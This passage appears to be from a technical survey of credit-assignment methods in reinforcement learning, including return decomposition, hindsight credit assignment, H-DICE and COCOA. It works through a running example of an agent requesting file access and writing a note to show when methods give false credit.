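In MuJoCo experiments with 30 runs per task, the method generally outperformed IRCR and RUDDER. It also did better in most tasks than a version without the variance penalty, so the penalty improves learning as well as reducing computation. In the access example, however, the variance penalty has the same effect as the penalty on squared weights. If the request and the note always occur together, all steps in an episode have equal rewards when each earns 0.4 if both occur and 0.2 if neither does. The note gets a credit of 0.2 because the method favors smooth rewards, without any evidence that the note did anything.

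### Giving the model more structure

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* introduces Diaster, which cuts the episode in two at a random point and trains a recurrent network to give each piece a reward so that the two rewards sum to the return. As in RUDDER, a step's reward is the change in the network's output when the step is added. This change depends on the agent's history, so another network learns its average for each state and action. The reward of a piece can be any function of its steps, which makes Diaster more flexible than a plain sum over steps.

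Across seven MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each, Diaster learned faster than randomized return decomposition and IRCR on most tasks and was slightly behind both on HumanoidStandup. One or five cuts per episode worked best. With no cut, the network fits only the whole return and does not learn which part of the episode produced it. With a cut after every step, the method becomes the ordinary least-squares fit. If the note and the request always occur together, a cut between them does not separate their contributions, because the two pieces only have to add up to 0.8.

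*Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents generative return decomposition, which tries to learn what causes the reward. The method describes the state and the action as lists of separate variables. It learns which variables affect each part of the next state and which affect the reward, and it multiplies each possible influence by a mask of 0 or 1. The training loss combines the least-squares fit to the return, the error in predicting the next state, and a penalty that removes unnecessary influences. The policy receives only the state variables that affect the reward directly or indirectly. In the access example, a correctly learned graph has links from the request to the permission and from the permission to the reward, but no path from the note to the reward.

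The main theoretical result is that the data determine both the graph and the hidden per-step rewards. The proof assumes that no unobserved factor affects several of the variables. That assumption would fail if, for example, a clear task description made the agent more likely both to write a note and to succeed, and the state did not include the description. Zhang and colleagues also report better performance than earlier methods on MuJoCo tasks.

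The proof also assumes faithfulness, which means that two variables are statistically independent only if the graph implies it. Faithfulness fails when the note and the permission always occur together, because the permission then adds no information about the outcome once we know whether the episode contains a note, even though the permission causes the outcome. The penalty on unnecessary influences would then favor keeping only one of the two, but the returns would not show which.

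### Synthetic Returns

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, decompose the reward at each step instead of the total return. They fit

rₜ ≈ g(sₜ) · Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ c(sₖ) + b(sₜ)

where b(sₜ) is what the current state alone predicts, c(sₖ) is the contribution of an earlier state, and g(sₜ), a number between 0 and 1, switches the earlier contributions on or off. After training, the agent receives c(sₜ), the synthetic return, as an extra reward as soon as it reaches a state. The method can thus skip any unrelated rewards in between. It assumes that each state contributes to the reward at only one later state.

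The clearest test is the game Key-to-Door. The agent has 15 steps to pick up a key, which earns no reward. It then has 60 steps to collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and finally 10 steps to open a door for a reward of 5, which requires the key. The standard agent, IMPALA, learned to collect the apples but not to pick up the key consistently. With synthetic returns it learned both, and the synthetic return spiked when it picked up the key and stayed close to zero for the rest of the episode. However, agents sometimes missed the key during training, so the data contained episodes with and without it.

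The main result is for the Atari game Skiing, in which the player learns only at the end how many gates it has missed. IMPALA with synthetic returns reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, against 43.5 billion for Agent57, the previous best agent, which Raposo and colleagues describe as a 25-fold improvement. Their figures show the best 4 of 40 runs in a search over settings, and they acknowledge that results varied substantially between runs.

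Pignatelli and colleagues write that the synthetic reward acts as a measure of causal influence. Raposo and colleagues are more careful, pointing out that when several earlier states predict the same part of a reward, the regression does not determine which of them gets the credit. As a possible remedy, they suggest fitting the states in order, so that the earliest explains as much of the reward as it can and each later one explains only what remains.

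If the note and the request always occur together and the request comes first, this remedy gives the request the whole 0.4 and the note nothing, but only because of their order. If the agent decided on both at the start and wrote the note first, the note would get the 0.4. Fitting in order can even give wrong credits where ordinary least squares gives correct ones. With the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the note written first, the note would get 0.32 and the request about 0.14, although the data are enough to show that the correct credits are 0 for the note and 0.4 for the request.

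### Assumptions from outside the episodes

More recent methods add assumptions or information. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) measures how strongly neighboring rewards correlate in MuJoCo tasks and fits the rewards with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby values vary together. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits the return among agents as well as over time, and adds the final observation and action to the model's input. It also turns the predicted rewards into positive fractions of the episode's reward, so an incidental note in a successful episode always receives some credit.

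Language models can supply knowledge that the episodes do not contain. *Latent Reward* (2024) uses a language model's knowledge of the task to help score performance on several meaningful dimensions and remove information irrelevant to the reward. In the access example, a language model would probably treat a progress note as no help in changing a file, so it could divide the credit between the note and the request even if they always occurred together. But that division could be wrong, for instance if a reviewer accepted only documented changes, and the returns would not correct the mistake.

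*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) applies the loss of randomized return decomposition to conversations that have only one overall rating, and adds implicit feedback from the conversation. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's principle to segments of a language model's written reasoning. Sampling continuations after every segment would be too slow for training or would require much coarser segments. The method instead estimates the expected reward using the model and a small set of known correct answers. Zhang lists RED and SPA-RL as the language-model counterparts of return decomposition.

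*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward along a graph of explanations. If the graph links a success to an event that explains it, the reward moves to that event, then to whatever explains that event, and so on until it reaches an event with no explanation, a maximum depth or a minimum amount of reward. The total reward stays the same. With a correct graph, the reward in the access example would move from the success to the permission and from there to the request. The note would get no reward, but only because no explanation mentions it, so the method depends on the explanations being correct.

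*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) uses a statistical test to find the parts of the state that the agent's actions control, and assigns credit only to the decisions that change them. On a watch-repair task in which one decision determines the return 50 steps later, this method needed an average of 1,532 episodes over 20 seeds, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. The test identified the controlled variables correctly in every run.

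However, an action can control something that has no effect on the return. In the access example, requests change the permission and notes change the log, so both would pass the test, and the credit would again depend on the returns. For language-model agents, Selvakumar replaces the test with a rule that selects every tool call that changes the state, which would also include the note. On AppWorld, a benchmark where agents complete tasks using software tools, the success rate rose from 0.354 to 0.458, but each version was run only once.

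### Episodes that would settle the split

Episodes with only the request or only the note would supply the missing evidence. If only the request affects success, episodes with just the request succeed with probability 0.8 and episodes with just the note with probability 0.4. If the two contributed 0.2 each, both kinds would succeed with probability 0.6. About 25 episodes with only the request would give an estimate of their success rate with a standard error of 0.08, which is usually enough to distinguish 0.8 from 0.6.

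When the agent writes the note with probability 0.9 after gaining access, it needs about 500 episodes to produce 25 with access but no note. Training makes these episodes rarer because both actions have received credit, so the policy takes both more often. Once the agent requests access in 99% of episodes and leaves out the note in 1% of those, collecting 25 takes about 2,500 episodes, and at 0.1% it takes about 25,000. Writing the note doesn't lower the reward, which would otherwise push the note's probability back down. An experimenter could produce the missing episodes by making the agent skip the note, but ordinary training doesn't do this.

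Episodes from early training, when the agent behaved more randomly, can help for as long as the learner keeps them. In Gangwani and colleagues' MuJoCo experiments, the agent stored its latest 300,000 steps, or 300 full-length episodes, plus only ten older episodes chosen for their high returns. In the access example, those ten would all be successes, and most would contain both the request and the note.

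## How does hindsight credit assignment work backwards from an outcome to an action?

Hindsight credit assignment evaluates a single decision, whereas return decomposition divides one return among all the steps of an episode. Hindsight credit assignment compares the probability that the agent would take the action in that state with the probability that it took the action there, given what happened afterwards. If the two probabilities are equal, the action gets no credit for the outcome.

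Harutyunyan and colleagues designed the method to address four difficulties. Returns are noisy, value functions can be inaccurate when the state is incomplete, credit depends on elapsed time, and an episode usually teaches the agent only about the actions it took, even if the outcome also contains information about the alternatives.

### The hindsight distribution

Suppose the agent is in state s, follows its policy, and reaches state y some steps later. The hindsight distribution h(a | s, y) is the probability that it took action a in s. Dividing this by the policy's probability π(a | s) gives the hindsight ratio. A ratio of 1 means that reaching y gives no information about whether the agent took a. The ratio is above 1 if a makes y more likely and below 1 if a makes y less likely.

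This follows from Bayes' rule. The probability that the agent takes a and then reaches y is π(a | s) · P(y | s, a). Counting backwards from y, it is also P(y | s) · h(a | s, y). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

The left side describes a past action given the future. The right side measures that action's effect on the future by how many times more likely the agent is to reach y if it takes a than if it follows its usual policy.

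Harutyunyan and colleagues use this identity to rewrite Q. Normally, Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus, for each later state, the reward there times the probability of reaching that state after a. By the identity, this probability equals the hindsight ratio times the probability of reaching the state under the usual policy. Therefore

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ · (h(a | s, Sₖ) / π(a | s)) · Rₖ ]

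where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over the later steps k = 1, 2, and so on, and the average is over episodes that start in s and follow the policy from the first step. The formula is exact because it only substitutes one expression for an equal one. Subtracting V(s) replaces each ratio by the ratio minus 1, the contribution coefficient, and the immediate reward by its difference from the policy's average immediate reward. A later reward in a state that the action doesn't make more or less likely then has a coefficient of 0, so it adds no noise to the action's credit.

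Strictly, h also depends on the number of steps between s and y. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the formula still holds if h is conditioned on the agent reaching y at some later time, with more distant times weighted less according to the discount factor.

The outcome can also be the return Z. Here h(a | s, Z) is the probability that the agent took a, given the return it went on to receive, and the advantage is

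A(s, a) = E[ (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z)) · Z ]

averaged over episodes in which the agent did take a. Q(s, a) is the average of Z over these episodes. To get V(s) from the same episodes, we have to weight each return by how much more or less common it is under the usual policy than after a, and by Bayes' rule this weight is π/h. Subtracting the two averages gives the formula.

In effect, this replaces the learned baseline in REINFORCE with Z · π/h. A baseline normally must not depend on the action. This one does, but its average is V(s) whichever action the agent took, so it still drops out of the average update.

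### Hindsight credit in the access example

In 100 episodes the agent succeeds 60 times on average, and 40 of those successes follow a request for access, so the hindsight probability of a request after a success is 2/3. The policy requests access with probability 0.5, so the request gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/(2/3) = 0.25. Not requesting access has a hindsight probability of 1/3 and gets 1 − 0.5/(1/3) = −0.5. The note is as common in successes as in failures, so its ratio is 1 and its credit is 0. After a failure the return is 0, so every credit is 0.

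| Action taken | Policy probability | Hindsight probability after a success | Credit after a success | Credit after a failure | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests access | 0.5 | 2/3 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Does not request access | 0.5 | 1/3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Writes the note | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not write the note | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average credits equal the advantages, as they do for REINFORCE, but the note now gets exactly 0 credit in every episode. The request's credit also varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.1 compared with 0.4 for REINFORCE.

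Some of this steadiness depends on the reward scale. If success earned 0 and failure −1, the advantages would be the same, but the request's credit would be 0 after a success and +1 after a failure, since a failure makes it less likely that the agent asked. The credit would still average +0.2, but its standard deviation would be 0.4 again. The note's credit is 0 on either scale.

### For a pass-or-fail outcome, the ratio is Q divided by V

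When the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the probability of success after an action is Q(s, a), and the probability of success under the usual policy is V(s). Bayes' rule then gives

h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

For the request, this ratio is 0.8/0.6 = 4/3, the same as (2/3)/0.5. The credit after a success is 1 − V/Q, or the advantage divided by Q. Anyone who knows Q and V can therefore calculate the hindsight ratio without looking backwards. Hindsight probabilities may be easier to learn than Q, but they contain the same information and add no causal knowledge.

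Hindsight credit assignment therefore has the same errors as a value function when the state omits a common cause. In the variant where the note usually follows access, suppose we calculate the policy and hindsight probabilities from a log without permissions. The note appears in 50% of all episodes and 63% of the successes, so it gets a credit of 0.21 after each success. Its credit averages +0.16, and the credit for leaving it out averages −0.16, which is the same false difference of 0.32 that the return predictor gave. If the state includes the permission, both probabilities are 0.9 for an agent with access, so the note gets a credit of 0.

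When the agent always writes a note after gaining access, a return predictor has no basis for splitting the credit between the two, but hindsight credit does. If the state includes the permission, the note has probability 1 under both the policy and the hindsight distribution, so it gets zero credit. But a useful request that the agent always makes also gets zero credit, because hindsight credit, like the advantage function, measures an action against the agent's usual behavior.

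The identity also shows that the return-conditional form may be unstable, because the credit after a success is at most 1 but has no lower limit. In a state with value 0.6, an action that leads to success only 5% of the time gets a credit of 1 − 0.6/0.05 = −11 when it succeeds. The average is correct, but only the few successful episodes contribute to it.

### Learning the distribution by classification

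The hindsight distribution is not known in advance, so the agent learns it as a classification task. Given a state and a later state or return, the classifier predicts which action the agent took in the earlier state. Training uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

Harutyunyan and colleagues expect the classifier to be easier to learn than a model of the environment, because it only has to choose among a few actions instead of predicting complicated future states. Often only a few actions could have led to a given future, even though an action may lead to many different futures.

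The state-conditional form also lets one episode update actions that the agent did not take. It averages over all episodes from a state, whatever the agent did there, so each episode gives an estimate of Q for every action. Suppose the final state in the access example records only whether the change went through. (If it also recorded the permission, the classifier could infer the request from it, a problem the next section covers.) After any success, the contribution coefficient is +1/3 for requesting access and −1/3 for not requesting it. A success therefore makes requests more probable even if a colleague made the change and the agent never asked. The classifier can learn this link only from other episodes in which requests preceded successes, so the method still needs experience of requesting access.

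Every action needs a non-zero probability because, if the agent never requests access, the classifier has no examples of requests and the ratio is 0/0.

The return-conditional form has the stricter requirement that each action must leave some chance of every return the policy can produce. Suppose colleagues never help, so the agent always fails without access. V is then 0.4 and the advantage of not requesting is −0.4. But every episode without a request has a return of 0, so not requesting always gets a credit of 0. The credit for requesting still correctly averages +0.4, so the update points in the right direction but is only half as large as it should be. The state-conditional form handles this case correctly because the hindsight probability of not requesting is 0 after a success, which makes the estimated Q of not requesting 0 as well.

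### Three diagnostic tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both forms on three small tasks against a standard policy-gradient method with a learned baseline. They averaged each result over 100 runs and trained the hindsight distribution alongside the policy.

In Shortcut, the agent moves along a chain of states, and at each one it can step to the next state or jump directly to the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, the goal gives a reward of 1, and an ordinary step also has a 10% chance of reaching the goal. With five states, the state-conditional form was faster than the standard method at learning to take the shortcut. In a separate test with a fixed policy and 1,000 episodes, it also estimated the shortcut's advantage more accurately than the standard method when the policy rarely took the shortcut, which is when updating untaken actions should help most.

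In the Delayed Effect task, the first action determines whether the final state brings a reward or a penalty, and the states in between look identical. A value function that updates from these middle states cannot learn which first action is better. Methods that use complete returns can, but they perform worse when the middle states give random rewards. The state-conditional form was the most robust to this noise. The return-conditional form performed only about as well as the standard method, because its classifier took the noisy return as input.

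The state-conditional form also succeeded when it had to rely on value estimates from the middle states, where an exact hindsight distribution would give a ratio of 1 and no useful signal. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that when the estimated value of a middle state is negative, the policy has recently preferred the bad first action. The classifier adapts to this preference faster than the policy does, so the ratio for the bad action rises above 1, and multiplying it by the negative value discourages that action. The success therefore came from errors in the learned distribution that happened to help.

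In the ambiguous bandit, the agent chooses once between two actions. Each action usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other action's state. The two states' rewards overlap heavily, with means of 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Both hindsight forms learned faster than the standard method. When the agent could not observe which state it had reached, only the return-conditional form kept its advantage.

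These tasks show that each form can help when its chosen outcome is informative, but they are tiny and each isolates a specific weakness. The return-conditional form was also sensitive to the number of bins used to group returns. Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger problems to future work.

### Atari games

*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) applied the state-conditional form to Atari games with neural networks. The direct implementation barely learned. One reason was that no reward is credited to the right action until the classifier has learned something useful, and training the classifier harder made it overfit.

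Negative returns caused a worse failure. Early in training, the classifier's predictions don't yet depend on the future state. A positive return then moves the policy towards these predictions, which does little harm, but a negative return moves it away from them until the agent always chooses the action with the lowest predicted probability.

Alipov and colleagues made three main changes. They built the policy into the classifier, so the network learns only a correction to the policy's probabilities. The hindsight ratio therefore starts close to 1, and an action gets no credit until there is evidence for it. They replaced the rewards with TD errors, which average zero under the current policy, so returns no longer stay negative. In one variant, they also capped the hindsight probability at three times the policy's probability to limit the size of the updates for untaken actions.

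In tests on 32 games with three runs each, the hindsight method did better than A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard policy-gradient method, on 10 games, about equally well on 8 and worse on 12. On the other two, Asteroids and Atlantis, it never improved on random play. It was no better than A2C overall, although some of the gains were large. In the shooting game Carnival, for example, it learned to hit a hidden windmill that A2C usually ignored.

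The classifier mostly credited the actions just before a reward and gave almost no credit to earlier ones. A much simpler way to do this is to cut off A2C's credit after a fixed number of steps. When Alipov and colleagues tried this, a cutoff of five steps matched the hindsight method on StarGunner. No cutoff they tried matched it on BeamRider, so the classifier had learned more than a short horizon there. On DemonAttack, the cutoffs beat both the hindsight method and ordinary A2C.

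On Breakout, the policy collapsed without the cap because the classifier made confident errors. Alipov and colleagues suspect that the classifier was tracking the player's paddle, whose position reveals recent moves whether or not they contributed to the reward.

### A moving target

In his master's thesis, *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) used small tasks to investigate why the method struggles. He repeated the original Shortcut and Delayed Effect experiments 1,000 times each. In Delayed Effect, he confirmed that the state-conditional form had a slight advantage early in training. In Shortcut, the ordinary policy gradient was consistently a little better, contrary to the original result.

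The disagreement may arise because every path in Shortcut ends at the goal, so reaching it gives no information about whether the agent took the shortcut unless the distribution also accounts for how long the agent took. When Schubert supplied a distribution that gave all the credit for the goal to the shortcut, the agent learned the task almost immediately. The exact distribution, which ignores time, was less effective, so even an exact distribution may be a poor measure of relevance if it conditions on the wrong information.

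Schubert made the two tasks harder by increasing the number of bad actions per state from 1 to 20. In Shortcut, this widened the policy gradient's lead over the hindsight method. In Delayed Effect with 20 states, the policy gradient barely learned, while the hindsight method still solved the task after a slow start.

Schubert attributes the slow start to a lag between the classifier and the policy. The hindsight distribution depends on the policy, so it changes with every update. There is also one distribution for every pair of states, so the number of distributions grows with the square of the number of states. With exact distributions calculated by hand, the hindsight method learned both tasks faster than the policy gradient. Training the classifier on two extra episodes per update also helped greatly but tripled the amount of experience used. Replaying old episodes instead barely helped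 in Shortcut and hurt performance in Delayed Effect, because those episodes came from earlier policies. Building the policy into the classifier, as Alipov and colleagues had done, helped in Delayed Effect and in a small version of Pong but not in Shortcut.

Schubert then added causal knowledge. He attached three irrelevant random variables, each with three values, to every state, which multiplied the number of states by 27. In Delayed Effect, the ordinary classifier had to learn about 27 × 27 = 729 combinations of a first state and a rewarding final state, while a classifier set to ignore the irrelevant variables had to learn only one. The informed version beat the ordinary one on every task and beat the policy gradient on Shortcut and Delayed Effect. In Pong, with one irrelevant variable, it also needed the built-in policy. This fits the Q-over-V identity, since Schubert supplied the helpful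 causal knowledge by hand.

### Hindsight-DICE

The return-conditional form divides by a learned probability, so a small error can have a large effect on the credit. Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023), in *Hindsight-DICE*, found that PPO with this form of credit was highly unstable in tasks where all reward arrives at the end. Restricting π/h to between 0 and 1 made learning more stable but slower. It also removes information. In the access example, π/h for not requesting access is 1.5 after a success, and reducing it to 1 changes the credit from −0.5 to 0, so the useless choice is no longer discouraged.

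H-DICE avoids the division. It borrows a technique for estimating how often one policy would visit the states and actions recorded from another. One network learns part of the ratio directly, and H-DICE multiplies its output by a second network's estimate of how likely the return was. With the default settings, both factors lie between 0 and 1.

Velu and colleagues compared H-DICE with ordinary PPO and the two direct versions, using three random seeds. H-DICE learned faster and reached higher returns on two grid worlds, on the spacecraft-landing task LunarLander, and on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Humanoid. It performed about as well as PPO and the restricted version on Swimmer and Walker. Its lead over PPO tended to be larger in longer episodes.

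It is less clear that better credit produced these gains. Velu and colleagues report the learned values for one state in a trained grid-world agent, where moving left leads into a fire and moving right leads to a diamond:

| Move | Return | Policy probability | Hindsight probability | π/h by division | π/h from H-DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, into the fire | −100 | 0.002 | 0.349 | 0.006 | 0.139 |
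| Left, into the fire | 69 | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Right, to the diamond | −100 | 0.845 | 0.210 | 4.019 | 0.139 |
| Right, to the diamond | 69 | 0.845 | 0.434 | 1.949 | 0.014 |

The hindsight probabilities are already doubtful. After a good return, a move to the diamond should be at least as likely as usual, but the classifier lowers its probability from 0.845 to 0.434. Dividing by this lower probability would then give the move a credit of about −65. H-DICE avoids this error, but in this state, at least, it gives the moves to the fire and the diamond nearly the same credit, −86 after a return of −100 and +68 after a return of 69. Both values are close to the plain return. Velu and colleagues argue that the H-DICE ratios follow the trend of the direct ones, though they acknowledge that this fails for the move to the left.

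H-DICE also lost almost no performance when its additional networks were updated up to 50 times less often than the policy, on data collected partly by older policies. Schubert's classifier, by contrast, performed worse with old data. H-DICE may be less sensitive because its ratios influence the credit too little for their errors to matter much.

Velu and colleagues expect the method to struggle when returns are only 0 or 1, because the returns then vary too little for the classifier to learn more than the policy itself. In the access example, which is such a task, every return is 0 and every action gets a credit of 0 until the agent first succeeds. As a remedy, they propose going back to hindsight distributions that condition on future states.

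## Why does it matter whether credit is measured against future states or future rewards?

Conditioning on future states gives misleading credit when a state records what the agent did earlier. If the final state in the access example includes the permission, that state shows whether the agent asked for it. The hindsight probability of the request is then 1 or 0, and no longer measures how much the request helped. Alipov and colleagues suspected the same problem in Breakout.

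In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) showed that this fault can cancel the method's whole benefit. Their alternative, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), keeps the mathematics of hindsight credit assignment but allows outcomes other than states. It estimates whether the agent would still have received each reward after a different action.

### The contribution coefficient

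COCOA describes each later step by a rewarding outcome, u, which may contain any information about that step's state, action and reward. The contribution coefficient of an action a in state s is

w(s, a, u) = N(u | s, a) / N(u | s) − 1 = h(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

where N(u | s, a) is the expected number of times that u occurs later in the episode if the agent takes a, and N(u | s) is the expected number if it follows its policy. The second form is the hindsight ratio minus 1. A coefficient of 1/3 means that the action makes the outcome a third more frequent than usual, and a coefficient of −1 means that the outcome never follows the action.

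The policy update after an episode is the sum, over all steps t, of

Rₜ · ∇ log π(Aₜ | Sₜ) + Σₐ ∇π(a | Sₜ) · Σₖ w(Sₜ, a, Uₜ₊ₖ) · Rₜ₊ₖ

with k running from 1 to the end of the episode. The first term is ordinary REINFORCE, applied only to the reward that arrives at the same step as the action. The second term handles all later rewards. The coefficient takes the place of the discount factor, so elapsed time no longer matters. The sum over a includes the actions that the agent did not take.

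Meulemans and colleagues compare three choices for the outcome u. Using the state as u gives nearly the same method as the state-conditional one of Harutyunyan and colleagues. COCOA-reward uses the numerical value of the reward. COCOA-feature uses a learned description of the object that produced the reward, taken from the last hidden layer of a network trained to predict rewards from states and actions.

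With exact coefficients, the update is correct on average if u is fully predictive of the reward, meaning that once we know u, also knowing the earlier state, the action and the delay doesn't help predict the reward. Using the reward itself as u trivially meets this condition. An outcome that recorded only "the episode has ended" would not, because a request changes the chance that the episode ends with a reward. Since every action leads to an ending, all coefficients would be 0 and the request would get no credit.

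Meulemans and colleagues also interpret the coefficient causally. It equals the effect of forcing the agent to take the action, provided that the state s contains everything that influences both the choice and the outcome. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists COCOA among the methods that give no credit to actions without a causal effect, but this is true only if the state meets that condition and the outcome is suitable. The coefficient is not a counterfactual in the strict sense, because it averages over random events instead of holding those of the episode fixed.

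### When the state is the whole transcript

Suppose the state in the access example is the complete transcript, and the reward arrives one step after the note, when a reviewer checks the file. If the agent wrote the note, the final transcript contains it, so the hindsight probability is 1 for writing it and 0 for not writing it. The policy probability of each is 0.5. The coefficient is therefore 1/0.5 − 1 = +1 for writing the note and 0/0.5 − 1 = −1 for not writing it. A success makes the agent more likely to write notes if it wrote one and less likely if it didn't, although the note doesn't affect success.

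If the outcome is the reward, the coefficients after a success are 0 for the note, +1/3 for requesting access and −1/3 for not requesting it, as in the previous section.

| Outcome | Requesting, after a success with a request | Requesting, after a success without one | Writing the note, after a success with a note | Standard deviation of the weight on requesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.75 |
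| Permission and result only | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reward | +1/3 | +1/3 | 0 | 0.16 |

After a failure the reward is 0, so every weight is 0. The weight on requesting averages +0.2, the correct advantage, in all three rows. But its variance is 21 times as large with the transcript as with the reward, so the agent needs about 21 times as many episodes to estimate the request's effect equally well.

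The weights in the first row are the same as those of REINFORCE without a baseline. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment where each sequence of actions leads to a different state. The hindsight probability is then 1 for the action taken and 0 for all others, which reduces the update to REINFORCE. In the access example, the method in the first row is therefore noisier than REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.6.

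An agent needs a detailed state to choose well, and the credit calculation needs one at the moment of the decision, because the note gets false credit if the log omits the permission. Detail does harm only in the outcome against which credit is measured. When states are described in enough detail, almost every action leads to a slightly different state, even if the reward is the same. For example, a musician who strikes a piano key slightly off centre ends up in a different state but produces the same sound. Meulemans and colleagues therefore expect the problem wherever states are images, continuous measurements or summaries of an agent's history.

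### Language-model agents

The state of a language-model agent is normally its transcript, which contains the task, everything the model has written and every tool response. Each action becomes part of every later state. Tool responses may be random, but the proof requires only that the actions can be read from later states. Exact hindsight credit measured against future transcripts would therefore be the same as REINFORCE for every action, whether the agent is requesting access or formatting a note.

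Recent methods for such agents define the outcome in different ways. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) conditions on a successful return, which avoids the problem. *GraphHCA* (2026) merges identical states from several attempts and calculates the hindsight ratio from the states' success probabilities. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still conditions its distribution on a future state, but has the language model estimate the probabilities from a prompt that includes the outcome. If that prompt contained the full later transcript, the exact probability of every action taken would be 1, so the estimate is useful only if the model does something other than read the action from the transcript.

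Rewards can also reveal actions. Suppose a grader deducts 0.01 from a successful episode if it contains a note. The reward for a success then reveals whether the agent wrote the note, since it is 0.99 with a note and 1 without. The weight on writing the note is +0.99 after a success with a note and −1 after a success without one. The weight averages −0.003, which is the correct advantage for a slightly harmful action, but each success moves the policy by more than 300 times that amount.

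Meulemans and colleagues point out that COCOA degrades in the same way as the state-based method whenever every state has its own reward value. They suggest grouping similar rewards together or adding noise to them before they reach the classifier. If the classifier treated 0.99 and 1 as the same outcome, the note would get a credit of 0 after every success. This would remove the noise but also the true penalty of 0.003, so it reduces variance but adds a small bias.

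### Why a coarser outcome gives less noise

The comparison in the table is a case of a general ordering. Meulemans and colleagues consider an environment in which only the final step brings a reward and the agent learns only one earlier decision. They prove that the variance of the update is lowest when the outcome is the reward, and that it stays the same or rises as the outcome includes more detail. Using the full state as the outcome gives the highest variance of these choices, and the variance of REINFORCE is at least as high.

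The proof is that an update with a coarse outcome is the average of the updates with a finer outcome, taken over the details the coarse outcome leaves out, and averaging cannot increase variance. In the access example, two thirds of successes include a request, so the transcript gives requesting a weight of +1 in those successes and −1 in the rest. These weights average to +1/3, the weight that the reward gives requesting in every success.

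Meulemans and colleagues tested the ordering in a less restricted setting, using decision trees with six actions per state and random rewards. They varied how many successor states neighboring states shared. The state-based method was as noisy as REINFORCE when there was no overlap, and it improved as the overlap grew. COCOA's variance rose from its reward-based level towards the state-based level as they split each reward value into more groups.

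All of this assumes exact coefficients, but a classifier has to learn them from data, and a very coarse outcome can make that harder. Suppose the agent in the access example also collects ten unrelated rewards of 1 in every episode. COCOA-reward treats these the same as the reward for success. After a request, the expected number of rewards of 1 is 10.8, compared with 10.6 under the usual policy, so the hindsight probability of the request is 0.5 × 10.8/10.6 = 0.509. The classifier must now distinguish 0.509 from 0.5, instead of 0.667 from 0.5. COCOA-feature avoids this because its learned description can separate objects that give the same reward.

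### The key-to-door experiments

Meulemans and colleagues ran their main tests on a one-dimensional version of the Key-to-Door game. The agent can pick up the key only at the first step, and the door hides a treasure. In an episode of length L, each apple is worth 2/L or 18/L at random and the treasure is worth 4/L. At L = 100 the treasure is worth 0.04, while chance moves the apples' total by about 0.8 in either direction, 20 times as much.

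They first gave every method exact coefficients or values, which they could calculate because the environment is small. With 100 steps between key and door, COCOA-reward solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a method that knew the true Q-values. Both forms of hindsight credit assignment did barely better than REINFORCE and did not learn to pick up the key consistently. The state includes whether the agent has the key, so the state-based method credited picking up the key, or failing to, with every apple that followed, as in the second row of the table above.

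In the second test, neural networks had to learn the coefficients and values. Both versions of COCOA needed fewer episodes to learn than all the alternatives: REINFORCE with and without a learned baseline, a learned Q-function, the two older hindsight methods, and TrajCV, a method that subtracts estimates of the luck in later steps. As the distance grew from 20 to 100, the other methods collected a smaller share of the treasures, while COCOA's share stayed fairly stable. The results are averages over 30 random seeds.

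COCOA's advantage comes from treating each reward separately. A Q-function has to predict the apples and the treasure together, so noise from the apples enters its estimate for the key. COCOA can learn that the key has a coefficient of 0 for apples and ignore them. In another test, the agent had up to three open tasks at once, each rewarded only later. COCOA again outperformed the other methods, and its coefficients linked each reward to decisions in the same task.

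COCOA-reward got noticeably worse when Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one kind of apple, but COCOA-feature did not. When they made the treasure harmful partway through training, COCOA-feature adapted almost at once, because it had already learned which actions lead to the treasure and only the sign of the reward had changed. The other methods had to relearn their models first.

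These environments are tiny, and Meulemans and colleagues designed them to isolate this difficulty. They contain many unrelated rewards, the setting where COCOA can help most. An agent with a single pass-or-fail reward has no unrelated rewards to separate, and its coefficient is Q/V − 1.

Meulemans and colleagues also acknowledge practical limits. The classifier still needs data from the current policy, and COCOA-reward can learn only from steps that brought a reward, of which there may be very few. Nor can the method easily cut an episode short and use a value estimate for the rest. A value estimate needs a state as its input, so the coefficient for that part must again condition on a state, and the noise returns. (They also found an error in the proof that Harutyunyan and colleagues gave for this truncated form, and supplied a corrected theorem.)

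### Noisy immediate rewards

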